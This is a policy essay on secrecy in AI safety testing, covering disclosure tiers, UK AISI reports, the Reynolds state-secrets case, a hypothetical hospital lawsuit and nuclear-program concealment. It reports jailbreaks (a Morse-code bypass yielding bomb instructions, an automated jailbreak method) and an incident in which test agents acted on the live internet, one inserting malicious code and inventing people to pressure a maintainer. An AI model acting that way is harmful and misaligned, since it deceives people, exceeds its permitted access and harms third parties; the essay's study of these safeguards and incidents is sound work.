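The case for classifying the fact that a safeguard failed is much weaker. In December 2025 the UK government announced that every system AISI had tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass, so an attacker learns little from hearing that another model's refusals failed. But the public can't judge a model without this information. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, note that a model with no dangerous abilities may be safe even if it refuses very little, while a model with dangerous abilities may be safe to offer online if its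 refusals hold. Readers need test results both with and without safeguards to tell which case applies. Bowen and colleagues want developers to give the full results of both to approved government bodies and a required minimum to the public. When they looked at Meta's public account of its tests of Llama 3.1 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, they found one vague sentence.

The case for classifying exact thresholds is harder to judge. A developer could adjust a model to score just under a published threshold, but a determined developer could also work out roughly where a secret one is by asking the government about several models. Voters can't do this, so secrecy probably hides the threshold better from them than from the companies it applies to.

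Someone still has to apply these distinctions in each report. One developer promises in its safety framework to publish results "with care taken to minimize information hazards". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the promise a fairly good score but asks for redaction criteria set in advance, so that the developer has less discretion. A classification guide for AI tests also needs such criteria, since marking all results Secret would ignore every distinction in the table.

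### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The most detailed scheme for dividing up a single study comes from the developers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* sets out what companies should report from tests of whether a model would help someone misuse biology. The forum is an industry body for frontier developers, and it describes the scheme as preliminary. Suppose a developer tests whether its model helps people with little training to solve problems in virology. The scheme would divide the report like this:

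- **Tier 1, the public.** Everyone learns the research question, the general field, the type of test, the participants' expertise, the model's name and the limitations of the study. The report gives the main findings in summary, including accuracy and the overall level of risk before and after safeguards. It includes an example question with hazardous details removed, such as the name of the virus. If the test was a public benchmark, the report gives the methods and results in full.
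- **Tier 2, trusted networks.** Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers and key vendors also get the full threat model, which sets out who might cause harm and how. They get the detailed methods, a detailed interpretation of the results, and a high-level account of how testers improved the model's performance.
- **Tier 3, private.** Specific vulnerabilities go only to those who need them to make decisions, such as the developer, the evaluator or a national security agency. The same tier covers private datasets and the data used to make the model better at biology.

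The tiers are defaults. The forum marks eight of its 18 categories, including model names and main findings, as dependent on the results. A summary finding may be too sensitive for the public if it confirms a new biological threat, for example. A developer can also share a vulnerability more widely after repairing it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

Two of the forum's rules conflict. It recommends naming a model that is available to the public, even though this may increase the hazard, because outside experts can then help fix the problem. But it recommends withholding the name if the tests found a vulnerability that could significantly increase biological risk. A released model with such a vulnerability falls under both rules, and users would most want an answer in this case.

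Under the scheme, the public also learns less as the danger grows. Some experts wanted more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, so that others can check the claim. If a model crosses a danger threshold, however, researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk. There is a good security reason for this, but it makes developers hardest to check when their models are most dangerous.

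The forum would share information more widely only with high confidence that doing so won't create a hazard, whereas Executive Order 13526 favors openness in cases of doubt. The forum also allows companies to withhold some material for commercial reasons. But a company that followed the scheme would tell the public which model it had tested, roughly how, and how risky the result was. The US government currently publishes none of this about American models.

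### What Britain's AI Security Institute publishes

AISI's record shows that a state body can publish findings about named models without revealing the attacks. In 2024 it reported on four models without naming them, as Bowen and colleagues note, but it now names the models it tests. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. The main test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

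AISI acknowledged that the simulated network had no active defenders and that the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, of an attack on industrial equipment. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10.

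The April post leaves out the exploits the model used, the prompts and the logs of its attempts. AISI doesn't state a rule for what it withholds there. Some of its findings also go to the government's national security partners, according to the UK government's factsheet on its testing, *AI Security Institute* (2025). A hospital can still act on the public part, because AISI advises organizations to apply security updates regularly and control access to their systems.

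AISI also publishes its own accidents. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July cyber test in which AI agents acted against real people and organizations on the live internet. This happened in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

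AISI told GitHub, which hosted the project, before publishing the report. It admitted that it had given the agents open internet access and had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran. Other laboratories need to know this to avoid the same mistake, though it is embarrassing for a government laboratory. Classifying the whole record would have spared the agency that embarrassment but kept the warning from other laboratories.

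AISI sometimes publishes more than a verdict. In February 2026 it introduced an automated technique for producing jailbreaks that work against the best-defended systems. In July AISI and CAISI, the American center, published a joint assessment that found Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. So at least one of CAISI's findings reached the public after the White House reportedly told the center to stop publishing.

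### Can a verdict alone help attackers?

A government that publishes only the verdict on a model may still show rivals where to look. The Frontier Model Forum calls this an attention hazard. Someone who reads that a model can take over a company network learns that the attack is possible and worth trying.

Sometimes the verdict reveals the method. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions a system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when people asked in Morse code. Anyone who reads that the refusals fail in Morse code knows the whole attack. A statement that the refusals fail for some unusual inputs would warn customers and tell attackers much less. A government should delay a verdict or make it more general when it points to a specific, unrepaired weakness in a model people can already use, because the risk is highest then.

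The worry is weaker for most verdicts about capability, because developers often announce the same thing themselves. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) publicly reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for cyber capability, and could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government had also reviewed the model, a process he called "productive". If the government now announced that Astra had passed its own threshold, a hostile state would learn very little, but a hospital would have an assessment from someone who wasn't selling the model.

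Publishing a verdict also alerts defenders who may not know they need to hurry. AISI argues that the gap between the best closed models and open-weight ones gives defenders time to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. A hospital can't use that time if the finding is secret. The laboratory in the hospital test could immediately warn every hospital that AI models can now break into weakly defended networks, without waiting for an update to the remote-access software.

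## What did the Reynolds case hide, and could the same privilege defeat a lawsuit over AI harm?

In *United States v. Reynolds*, the Air Force withheld an accident report showing that a bomber had been unsafe to fly. Three widows sought the report to prove that negligence had killed their husbands. In 1953 the Supreme Court let the government keep it secret, even from the trial judge. The decision set the rules for the modern state secrets privilege, the government's right to keep evidence out of a lawsuit because disclosure would endanger national security. The same privilege could defeat a hospital's lawsuit against an AI developer, even though the defendant would be a private company. The hospital's chances would depend mostly on how much it could prove without the classified test results.

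### The crash at Waycross

On October 6, 1948, a B-29 bomber took off from an air base in Georgia to test secret electronic equipment for Project Banshee, an attempt to build a pilotless aircraft that could bomb distant targets. *The Irony of a Faustian Bargain* (Rudenstine, 2013) reports that B-29 engines caught fire so often that the Air Force required heat shields on all of them from May 1947. A maintenance report from the following month recorded that this plane's shields were missing, and the plane still didn't have them when it took off 16 months later.

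At about 18,500 feet, one engine lost pressure, then caught fire. The pilot tried to shut it down but also hit the switch for a working engine on the other wing. When the bomb bay doors opened, the plane went into a spin, pinning people in place, and broke up over the town of Waycross. Nine of the 13 people aboard died, including the civilian engineers Albert Palya, William Brauner and Robert Reynolds. The local newspaper reported the next day that the plane had been testing secret electronic equipment.

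The Air Force's first inquiry did not explain the fire or mention the missing heat shields. Frank Folsom, an executive at RCA, which employed two of the dead engineers, then wrote to the head of the Air Force. He complained that nobody had briefed the engineers on how to bail out, and asked for the official accident report and an independent inspector on future test planes. His letter prompted a second investigation, which Colonel John Persons completed in January 1949. The Air Force marked Persons's report Secret and sent Folsom a two-page letter instead. The letter left out the heat shields and assured him that no aircraft flew when its safety was in question, except in an extreme emergency. So even before anyone sued, the Air Force had concealed a hazard from a company that could have kept its engineers off such planes.

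### The widows' lawsuit

The widows sued in 1949 under the Federal Tort Claims Act, a 1946 law that lets people sue the federal government for negligence on much the same terms as a private defendant. They asked for the accident report and the statements of the three surviving crew members. The government refused, at first because Air Force regulations kept such reports internal. After Judge William Kirkpatrick ruled for the widows, the Secretary of the Air Force, Thomas Finletter, filed a formal claim of privilege, stating that the plane had been on a secret mission. The Air Force's chief lawyer, Reginald Harmon, added that disclosure would seriously hamper national security, flying safety and the development of secret equipment. He offered to let the widows' lawyers question the survivors about anything unclassified.

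Kirkpatrick ordered the government to show him the documents so he could decide whether they were privileged. The government refused, arguing that it alone, not the courts, could decide what to withhold, as ABA Journal's *March 9, 1953* (2015) recounts. Kirkpatrick therefore treated the government's negligence as established and awarded the widows $225,000.

The appeals court upheld him in December 1951, in an opinion by Judge Maris (*Reynolds v. United States*, 1951). According to a summary the constitutional scholar Louis Fisher later gave the Senate (*Statement by Louis Fisher*, 2008), Maris compared the case to a criminal trial, in which prosecutors who don't want to reveal an informer can drop the charges. Similarly, the government in a civil suit could produce the documents or keep them and risk losing. Maris also thought it would be a small step from the privilege the government wanted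 to one that covered records "merely because they might be embarrassing to government officers".

### The Supreme Court's test

The Supreme Court reversed this decision by six votes to three on March 9, 1953. Chief Justice Vinson (1953), in *United States v. Reynolds*, called the privilege well established, although he conceded that American courts had little experience with it. His test works like this:

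1. Only the government can claim the privilege. A private party can neither claim it nor waive it.
2. The head of the department that controls the information must make a formal claim after personally considering the matter.
3. The judge decides whether there is a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would expose military matters that should stay secret for the sake of national security.
4. The more the other side needs the evidence, the harder the judge should probe the claim.
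5. Once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake, "even the most compelling necessity" cannot overcome the privilege.

Vinson wrote that a judge who finds from the circumstances alone a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets should not insist on reading the evidence, even in private. He found such a danger because the plane's main purpose had been to test secret equipment, which the accident report would probably mention. He doubted that the widows needed the report because they could question the survivors. He also saw nothing to suggest that the equipment had caused the crash, so he thought they should have been able to prove their case without discussing it. But if the equipment had nothing to do with the crash, a report on the cause might have said little about it, which a judge could have checked by reading the report.

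Vinson defended his approach by comparing the privilege to the right against self-incrimination. A witness who had to explain exactly why an answer would incriminate him would reveal the answer. The comparison works less well for a document that a judge reads alone, because only the judge would learn the secret. Maris had similarly argued that judges are public officers with responsibilities as great as those of department heads, and that the government could explain any background to them in private. The three dissenting justices agreed with him.

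The ruling sent the case back to Kirkpatrick's court. In the government's 2006 *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, Clement, Keisler and colleagues write that the widows' lawyers apparently did question the survivors. The widows then settled for $170,000, about three-quarters of the original award.

### What the secret report contained

Judith Loether was seven weeks old when her father, Albert Palya, died in the crash. In February 2000 she found a website that kept military accident reports and learned that she could get the one on her father's plane. According to the ABA Journal, the Air Force had declassified the report in 1996, though other accounts give the year as 2000.

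Rudenstine quotes three conclusions that Persons had reached. The plane was not considered "safe for flight" because it did not comply with two technical orders on its engines. The fire started because part of the engine's exhaust system failed. The Air Force had broken its own regulation by not properly briefing the passengers and crew. The technical orders were the ones that required heat shields, and their stated purpose was to eliminate "a definite fire hazard".

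Neither Persons's report nor the survivors' statements described the secret equipment, according to Rudenstine and Fisher. When the government later had to show that the report was sensitive, it pointed to three details: the project belonged to the 3150th Electronics Squadron, it needed aircraft capable of dropping bombs, and those aircraft had to operate at or above 20,000 feet. Fisher points out that newspaper readers knew most of this the day after the crash, and that the Air Force could easily have blacked out such details and released the rest. The widows were looking for evidence of negligence and did not need the squadron's name.

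### Did officials defraud the court?

The families went back to court in 2003. According to Inside the Air Force (2003), their petition sought only attorneys' fees and the money the widows had lost by settling, not a change to the rules on the privilege. The Supreme Court declined to hear them, so they filed a new suit in a lower court. They argued that Finletter and Harmon had misrepresented the report and so committed "fraud upon the court", one of the few grounds for reopening such an old judgment.

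The case reached the Third Circuit, the same appeals court that had sided with the widows in 1951, and this time it ruled against the families. Judge Aldisert (2005), in *Herring v. United States*, required them to show an intentional fraud, by an officer of the court, that was directed at the court and actually deceived it. Because the families were accusing the two officials of lying under oath, they also had to show that the officials' statements had no truthful interpretation. Much of the case then depended on what the word "its" meant in Finletter's statement. He had written that the airplane "carried confidential equipment on board", and that disclosing "its mission or information concerning its operation or performance" would be harmful. The families took "its" to mean the equipment. Aldisert thought it more naturally meant the airplane, and he noted that the widows' own lawyers had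 read it that way in 1952. If Finletter was claiming that the workings of the B-29 were secret, then the report did contain what he said it did, because it was full of details about the plane's engines.

This is a reasonable reading of the sentence, but it makes the problem with the privilege worse. If the workings of the B-29 were secret, so were the missing heat shields, and the evidence of negligence was the military secret. The trial judge in the 2003 suit had accepted something close to this, since he thought details of the plane's "glitches" and their remedies could have compromised national security in the wrong hands. The same argument could be made about almost any dangerous machine, because a description of how it fails can help an enemy as well as a victim.

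Clement and colleagues also argued that the Air Force had legitimately feared that disclosure might expose Project Banshee, and that a newspaper story about a secret does not officially confirm it. Their strongest argument was that cases would never end if the many parties who had lost or settled lawsuits because of the privilege could return to court whenever the government declassified the documents. In May 2006 the Supreme Court declined to hear the families' appeal. So even when declassified documents show that a claim of privilege was unjustified, the people who lost because of it may get no remedy.

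### Which accusations survive?

The evidence still largely supports the accusation of negligence. The Air Force's own investigator found that the plane was unsafe and that the people aboard had not been properly briefed. No court held a trial on whether heat shields would have prevented the deaths, and the pilot's mistake with the wrong engine probably played a part. But the investigator's report would have been strong evidence for the widows.

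The claim that the report held no important secret mostly holds up too. Nobody has pointed to anything in it about how the equipment worked. Aldisert didn't decide whether the three details were sensitive, but he cautioned that nobody can now tell which scraps of information would have interested a Soviet spy 50 years earlier. That warning is fair, and it would have justified removing a few lines, but it hardly justifies withholding the whole report from a judge.

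The accusation that officials lied is harder to prove. Finletter's claim was vague enough to be true on one reading, and there is no clear evidence that he meant to deceive the Court. *Original 'state secrets' case papers not 'fraud on court'* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2005) goes beyond this evidence in reporting that the declassified records showed the sworn statements to be false. But Rudenstine found that two of the government's answers to the widows' written questions were false, and the letter to Folsom was badly misleading.

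But concealment doesn't require a lie. The widows needed to know about the heat shields, and the Air Force could have told them without describing the secret equipment.

### How courts have extended the privilege

In Reynolds, the privilege covered a few documents, and the widows could still pursue their lawsuit. Courts have since used the privilege to end entire lawsuits. Rudenstine argues that Vinson created a privilege that is absolute in practice and "almost always fatal" to the person suing. The Christian Science Monitor reported that by 2006 the government had invoked it more than 60 times and judges had upheld it in all but five instances. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press gave a figure of at least 900 cases in 2005, so the two probably counted different things.

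The closest precedents for a lawsuit over AI harm may be *Zuckerbraun v. General Dynamics* (1991) and *Bareford v. General Dynamics* (1992), which arose from a 1987 Iraqi missile attack that killed 37 sailors on the USS *Stark*. Sailors' families and survivors sued the companies that had made the ship's defensive weapons, claiming that the weapons were defective. The government intervened to claim the privilege, and the courts dismissed both cases. Rudenstine cites *Zuckerbraun* for the rule that a judge may dismiss a case if the privilege keeps a defendant from establishing a valid defense. The rule is meant to be fair to defendants, but a dismissal leaves injured people with nothing, however strong their evidence is.

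Four later cases matter as well.

*Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010) also involved a private defendant. Five men said the company had planned the flights on which the CIA took them to be interrogated and tortured abroad. The government intervened before the company had answered the complaint. A federal appeals court dismissed the case by six votes to five. The majority thought that any trial would create an unacceptable risk of exposing secrets, even if the men could make their case from public evidence.

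In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the Navy had canceled a contract for a stealth aircraft and wanted $1.35 billion back. The contractors claimed that the government had caused their delays by withholding what it knew about stealth technology, and they wanted about $1.2 billion more. The privilege made it impossible to try that defense, so the Supreme Court left both sides where they had been on the day they went to court, and neither got money from the other. The justices presented this as a last resort for disputes over government contracts. The decision doesn't govern a suit between a hospital and a software company, but it does show that when a court can't safely decide who is right, the loss stays with whoever has already suffered it.

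In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the government could refuse to confirm the existence of a secret prison in Poland, even though journalists and a European court had already described it. A prisoner at Guantánamo Bay had wanted two former CIA contractors to testify about his treatment in the Polish prison, and the Court held that confirmation by them would amount to confirmation by the CIA itself. Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, citing the Reynolds accident report as a reason for judges to be more skeptical of secrecy claims.

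In *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Congress had not displaced the privilege when it passed a surveillance law that tells judges to review certain secret evidence in private. Three Muslim men in California had relied on that law in a suit accusing the FBI of spying on them because of their religion. Justice Samuel Alito, who had been on the panel that rejected the families' claim in *Herring*, wrote the opinion and noted that the law's text did not mention the privilege. The Court did not decide when a judge may dismiss a case because the defense depends on secret evidence.

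The Justice Department has also limited its own use of the privilege. As Rudenstine notes, the Obama administration adopted a policy under which the department reviews claims of the privilege. The September 2009 policy requires the attorney general's approval and a risk of significant harm to national security. It prohibits using the privilege to hide violations of law or prevent embarrassment, much as Executive Order 13526 does for classification. If the privilege blocks a case that includes credible accusations of government wrongdoing, the department is supposed to refer them to an inspector general. It is unclear whether the department still follows the policy, and nobody can enforce it in court. The referral rule covers only government wrongdoing, so it would not apply to a negligent AI developer.

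### A hospital sues an AI developer

Suppose the government laboratory's hospital test stays classified. Ten months later, a criminal persuades an AI agent running on the same model to attack a real hospital. The agent disables the hospital's systems for six days. The hospital cancels operations, loses $20 million and sues the developer for negligence. To win, it has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the damage. Its best evidence is in the classified test report, which records that the laboratory overcame the model's refusals in an afternoon and told the developer so.

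The hospital asks the developer for all its safety testing records. The developer can't lawfully hand over the classified report, and it can't claim or waive the privilege, so it alerts the government. The government intervenes, and the head of the department that controls the report formally claims the privilege. The claim probably comes with a general public statement and a classified one that only the judge may read. If the government follows the example of *Jeppesen*, it may also ask the judge to dismiss the whole case at once.

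The judge then has several options.

A judge could accept the privilege claim without reading the report, as the Supreme Court did in Reynolds. The judge could reason that a test of a model's ability to attack networks very likely contains details that would help an attacker.

**The judge could read the report in private.** Vinson's test supports probing further here, because the hospital needs the report much more than he thought the widows needed theirs. Judges sometimes do this. The Federation of American Scientists describes a 2008 case in which a federal judge in Illinois held hearings and reviewed the disputed documents privately. But the hospital's lawyers would probably not be allowed to see the report, so they couldn't point out anything the judge missed.

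The government could provide a substitute for the secret evidence that blacks out the software flaw and the wording that got past the refusals but leaves in the date and the result. Or the parties could agree on a single sentence that the developer knew by a certain day that its refusals could fail. Either would give the hospital most of what it needs and reveal very little to an attacker. Congress has created a procedure for such substitutes in criminal trials but no general one for civil cases, so much would depend on the government's cooperation. The government could object that even a date is sensitive. Rudenstine describes a "mosaic theory", which courts have accepted, that trivial facts can reveal a secret when an expert combines them with others.

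If the judge upholds the privilege and there is no substitute for the report, they either exclude the report or dismiss the case, depending on what evidence remains.

| What the judge finds | What happens | Who bears the $20 million loss |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital has enough other evidence, and the developer can defend itself without the report | The trial goes ahead without the report | Whichever side loses at trial |
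| The hospital can't show negligence without the report | The developer wins | The hospital |
| The hospital has enough evidence, but the developer needs classified material for a valid defense | The judge may dismiss the case | The hospital |
| Any trial would risk exposing secrets | The judge dismisses the case, perhaps at the start | The hospital |

Only the first outcome gives the hospital a chance of compensation, and the third would probably seem the most unfair to it. Suppose the developer repaired the refusals after the test, and the laboratory tested them again and found that they worked. The second test might be the developer's best defense, and it would be classified too. It would be unfair to hold the developer liable while forbidding it to present that defense. But if the court dismisses the case, a hospital with good evidence of its own loses because of a document it has never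 seen.

In 2008 Fisher raised a similar objection to a Senate bill meant to reform the privilege. The bill would have let judges dismiss claims when the loss of secret evidence "would substantially impair" a valid defense. Fisher feared that this would give immunity to telephone companies that had helped the government with illegal surveillance. He wanted the bill, which Congress never passed, to state that the privilege could not shield illegal conduct.

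### How the hospital's case would differ from Reynolds

In Reynolds the government was the defendant, so Kirkpatrick could penalize it for refusing to show him the report by treating its negligence as established. A judge in the hospital's case couldn't fairly do this, because the government would have nothing at stake in the verdict and the developer would be penalized for a refusal it had no power to reverse. The solution that two courts chose for the widows, and that the Supreme Court rejected, would hardly make sense for the hospital, which would be worse off than the widows in this respect.

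The hospital would probably have better evidence than the Reynolds plaintiffs had, though. The Air Force owned the plane, employed the surviving crew and controlled both investigations. An AI developer usually has test results, internal messages and logs of what its agents did, and the hospital has records from its own network. The hospital could also question the developer's engineers about anything outside the classified test. A victim with reports as detailed as those on the Hugging Face break-in might not need the government's test at all. This advantage depends on the developer's records staying unclassified, and they might not if they contain government findings or describe the same weaknesses.

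The government would also have less reason to hide the truth, because it would not be trying to avoid paying damages for its own mistake, as it was in Reynolds. But it might have other motives. If the laboratory knew the refusals were weak and warned only the developer, a trial would show that officials had left hospitals exposed. And if an intelligence agency relied on the same developer's models, it might not want the company's engineers to testify in open court. A judge who doesn't read the report has no good way to tell these motives from a real fear of helping attackers.

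Classified AI testing also creates a risk that didn't exist in 1948. Because the testing is voluntary, a developer that expects lawsuits might sign up so that its worst results end up in a classified report rather than a public one. The government would decide whether to claim the privilege, so the developer couldn't count on it. But the developer would risk little by cooperating, and suing would become harder as more of the important evidence came from classified tests.

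The hospital could instead sue the government for failing to warn it about the flaw. This would be closer to Reynolds, where the government was also the defendant. But the Federal Tort Claims Act has an exception for decisions that involve official discretion and policy judgment, and the choice of whom to warn about a security threat would probably fall under it. The hospital might lose before anyone argued about the test report.

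Congress could make the outcome fairer by requiring judges to read disputed AI test reports and letting them order an unclassified summary of what the developer knew. It could also set up a fund for victims whose lawsuits the privilege has blocked, so that one hospital would not bear all the losses from a secret that protected everyone else. After *Fazaga*, a law changing how courts handle such evidence would have to refer clearly to the privilege. A law that only required government testing would leave the privilege unchanged and produce more classified reports for it to cover.

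## What did secrecy conceal in the nuclear weapons complex, and why?

Officials who ran the US nuclear weapons complex hid experiments on hospital patients, a deliberate release of radioactive iodine, and the loss of hundreds of thousands of pounds of mercury. They hid the experiments mainly because they feared lawsuits and bad publicity. The iodine release was part of a secret intelligence project, and the mercury figures could have helped the Soviet Union estimate how fast the United States was building hydrogen bombs. Secrecy kept all this from the public for decades, but it probably didn't cause the harm by itself. The same officials also set their own safety limits, often worked to urgent deadlines, and answered to no outside regulator.

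The complex was a network of government-owned plants and laboratories, many run by private contractors. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency, took it over from the wartime Manhattan Project on January 1, 1947, and the Department of Energy is responsible for it today. In Reynolds, keeping a report secret denied evidence to three families, but whole towns lay downwind or downstream of some of these plants.

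### The 1947 instruction

Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the bomb program injected plutonium into 18 people to learn how the body distributes and excretes it. Nobody expected the injections to help the patients. The fullest account is in the *ACHRE Report*, which President Clinton's Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments completed in October 1995.

In December 1946 a senior medical officer, Hymer Friedell, recommended declassifying a report on two of the patients because he thought it revealed nothing that the rules protected. On February 28, 1947, a declassification officer at the new AEC objected that the report could expose the doctors and the government to "a devastating lawsuit". The officer thought the patients had probably consented, but no document recorded their consent. The AEC's medical and public relations staff also opposed release, and officials reclassified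 the report on March 31.

Colonel O. G. Haywood of the AEC then turned this decision into a general policy. On April 17 he instructed the Oak Ridge office in Tennessee to release no document that mentioned human experiments and "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". He wrote that such documents should be classified Secret. Deseret News' *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994) quotes the instruction, and Valtin (2012) transcribed the memo. Staff at first applied the instruction so broadly that it covered routine medical checks on plant workers. In May another colonel narrowed it to experiments in which someone had deliberately put material into a person's body.

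The AEC was also writing ethical rules for future experiments at the time. In two letters that year, its general manager, Carroll Wilson, required that patients stand a chance of benefiting and that their consent be recorded in writing. Officials then used these rules to decide which old experiments to declassify, which gave them more reason to hide the experiments that looked worst. They could release a study that had met the rules, but the plutonium injections had broken them and so had to stay secret. Wilson told a doctor who wanted to publish his research that the problem was one of "medical ethics and legal rights", according to The Spokesman-Review. In public, AEC officials said they limited secrecy to what national security required.

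In July 1947 the directors of biology and health at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, said that releasing the plutonium reports would not harm the national interest. The AEC still refused, on the grounds that the doctors had given the plutonium for reasons other than treatment. The best defense of the officials is that they may have thought a public outcry could itself endanger the bomb program, a possibility the Advisory Committee allowed for. The Committee also found that the classification rules of the time let officials protect the government's "prestige" as well as its security, so Haywood may not have broken any rule. But even if every official involved acted in good faith, this was concealment, because the patients and their families needed the information and neither Friedell nor the Argonne directors had found anything in the reports that would help an enemy.

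The secrecy lasted much longer than the original fear of a lawsuit could explain. The Harvard Crimson's *Official Denied Existence of Govt Radiation* reported that an AEC official denied in 1950 that such experiments existed. That year, doctors at Los Alamos and Rochester wrote a full account of the injections. It became the basis for widespread plutonium safety procedures, but the public could not obtain it until 1971. Although President Truman limited classification to national security in 1951, officials reportedly still cited public relations in the early 1970s as a reason to withhold details of the injections.

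House subcommittee staff described many of the human experiments in 1986, but few people noticed. In November 1993 the *Albuquerque Tribune* published an investigation of the plutonium injections, and Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary opened the department's files. Haywood's instruction became public in 1994, 47 years after he wrote it.

### The Green Run

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and the US Air Force wanted to know how much plutonium the Soviets could make. Plutonium plants release radioactive gases, so an aircraft with sensitive instruments might find a plant and measure its output. The Air Force had tried this at Hanford, the US plutonium plant in Washington State, but the instruments lost the trail within two miles because the plant filtered its gases too well. On October 25 representatives of the Air Force, the Atomic Energy Commission and General Electric,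 which ran Hanford, agreed to make a dirtier release on purpose.

They did this by skipping two safety steps. Hanford's workers normally let used reactor fuel cool for at least 90 days before dissolving it to extract the plutonium. The most dangerous gas, iodine-131, loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so less than 0.1 percent is left after 90 days. On the night of December 2, 1949, they began dissolving fuel that had cooled for only 16 days and still held a quarter of its iodine-131. They also left the scrubbers off, which normally removed about 90 percent of the iodine from the plant's exhaust. Fuel that has hardly cooled is called "green", so the test became known as the Green Run.

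GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), by Congress's investigative agency, reports that the test released about 7,800 curies (a unit of radioactivity) of iodine, almost twice the predicted amount. A 1992 recalculation put the figure at about 11,000. The plume hung over the area for several days instead of blowing away, and shifting winds carried it over populated areas. Readings on plants reached as much as 400 times the level that Hanford's scientists considered safe for livestock over the long term, and those in animals' thyroid glands reached about 80 times the permitted level. One of the officials responsible later said the plant's own staff had decided to go ahead in such weather, while another said the Air Force had insisted.

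Hanford's manager, Herbert Parker, judged the risk to personnel "negligible" but wrote that his safety staff would resist repeating the test. Nobody warned the people living nearby, and GAO found no sign that anyone estimated the doses they received. The AEC issued a classified report on the test in May 1950.

The public learned of the Green Run because local activists kept asking for records. In February 1986 the Department of Energy responded by releasing 19,000 pages on Hanford's early years, and reporters and residents found the test's name in them, according to the Advisory Committee. By 1989, Freedom of Information requests and appeals had forced the release of most of the 1950 report. The Air Force was still keeping several passages secret in 1993. GAO's investigators read them and found no sign that the planners had meant to test the effects of radiation on people.

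The Green Run probably did little harm compared with Hanford's routine releases. From 1944 to 1947 the plant put nearly 685,000 curies of radioactive iodine into the air, around 80 times as much as the Green Run. Its staff worried about this early on. In 1946 a Hanford biologist visited local farms with two security agents and posed as a Department of Agriculture specialist to measure the iodine in the animals' thyroids without the farmers knowing. In July 1990 the government first acknowledged that these releases could have made people ill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Tells of ‘40s Radiation in Northwest* (1990).

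The purpose of the Green Run was a legitimate secret. If the Soviets had known that American aircraft were looking for these gases, they could have filtered them out. But the Advisory Committee distinguished between the purpose of a dangerous activity, the technology behind it, and the fact that it puts people at risk, and argued that a government may need to hide only some of these. During atomic bomb tests, for example, officials often warned the public while keeping the bomb's design secret. The committee said it was not equipped to judge whether a warning before the Green Run would have revealed too much.

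A warning would also have been less useful than it sounds, because scientists did not yet know that children took in most of the radioactive iodine by drinking milk from cows that had grazed on contaminated grass. Officials might have told families to close their windows but not to stop drinking the milk. Nearly all the iodine had decayed within three months. By 1986 it was too late to avoid the exposure, although people who had been children in 1949 could still ask a doctor to examine their thyroids. The government also lost credibility because of the delay. When it later paid for a study of illness around Hanford, some residents had already decided not to believe the results. AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) quotes the committee's overall judgment that, in the experiments and releases it studied, the radiation probably did less damage than the secrecy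 and the later failures to be honest about it.

### Mercury at Y-12

The secret at Y-12, a weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was probably the most valuable of the three. Hydrogen bombs need lithium-6, a light form of lithium, and from the early 1950s Y-12 separated it from ordinary lithium using enormous quantities of mercury. The government didn't want the Soviets to know how much lithium-6 the plant was making, and anyone who knew how much mercury the plant used and lost might have roughly estimated the amount.

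The mercury ran through pumps, pipes and valves at high pressure and often leaked. Some of it reached East Fork Poplar Creek, which starts inside the plant and flows through the town. According to *History of mercury use and environmental contamination at the Oak Ridge Y-12*, the plant used about 11 million kilograms between 1950 and 1963 and lost about 3 percent of it (roughly 730,000 pounds) to the air, the ground and the creek. That loss nearly matches a 1983 government estimate that the EPA cites. The Department of Energy (2019) estimates that 240,000 pounds went directly into the creek and that about 2 million pounds were lost to the environment or unaccounted for. The last figure is very uncertain because the plant kept poor inventories.

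Many people at Y-12 knew about the mercury. The plant's safety staff tested the air, workers' urine and creek water, and rotated exposed workers to other jobs. In 1977 Union Carbide, the contractor that ran the plant, compiled an inventory showing that about 2.4 million pounds of mercury were lost or unaccounted for. Oak Ridge residents and state environmental regulators did not see the inventory.

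In December 1981, Steve Gough, a biologist at the neighboring national laboratory, and his brother Larry, a government geochemist, collected plants along the creeks and found high levels of mercury. On November 17, 1982, the *Appalachian Observer*, a small weekly newspaper, filed a Freedom of Information request for the mercury data. Slavin (2018), who edited the newspaper, recalls that officials had told state regulators the data were classified, and that the regulators never asked to have them declassified. This is his own account, and he is proud of the scoop, but an official history confirms that a local newspaper's request prompted the release. The department published a declassified version of the inventory on May 17, 1983. Representatives Al Gore and Marilyn Lloyd held a hearing in Oak Ridge that July, and Lloyd said she was "most displeased" that the department had withheld the information.

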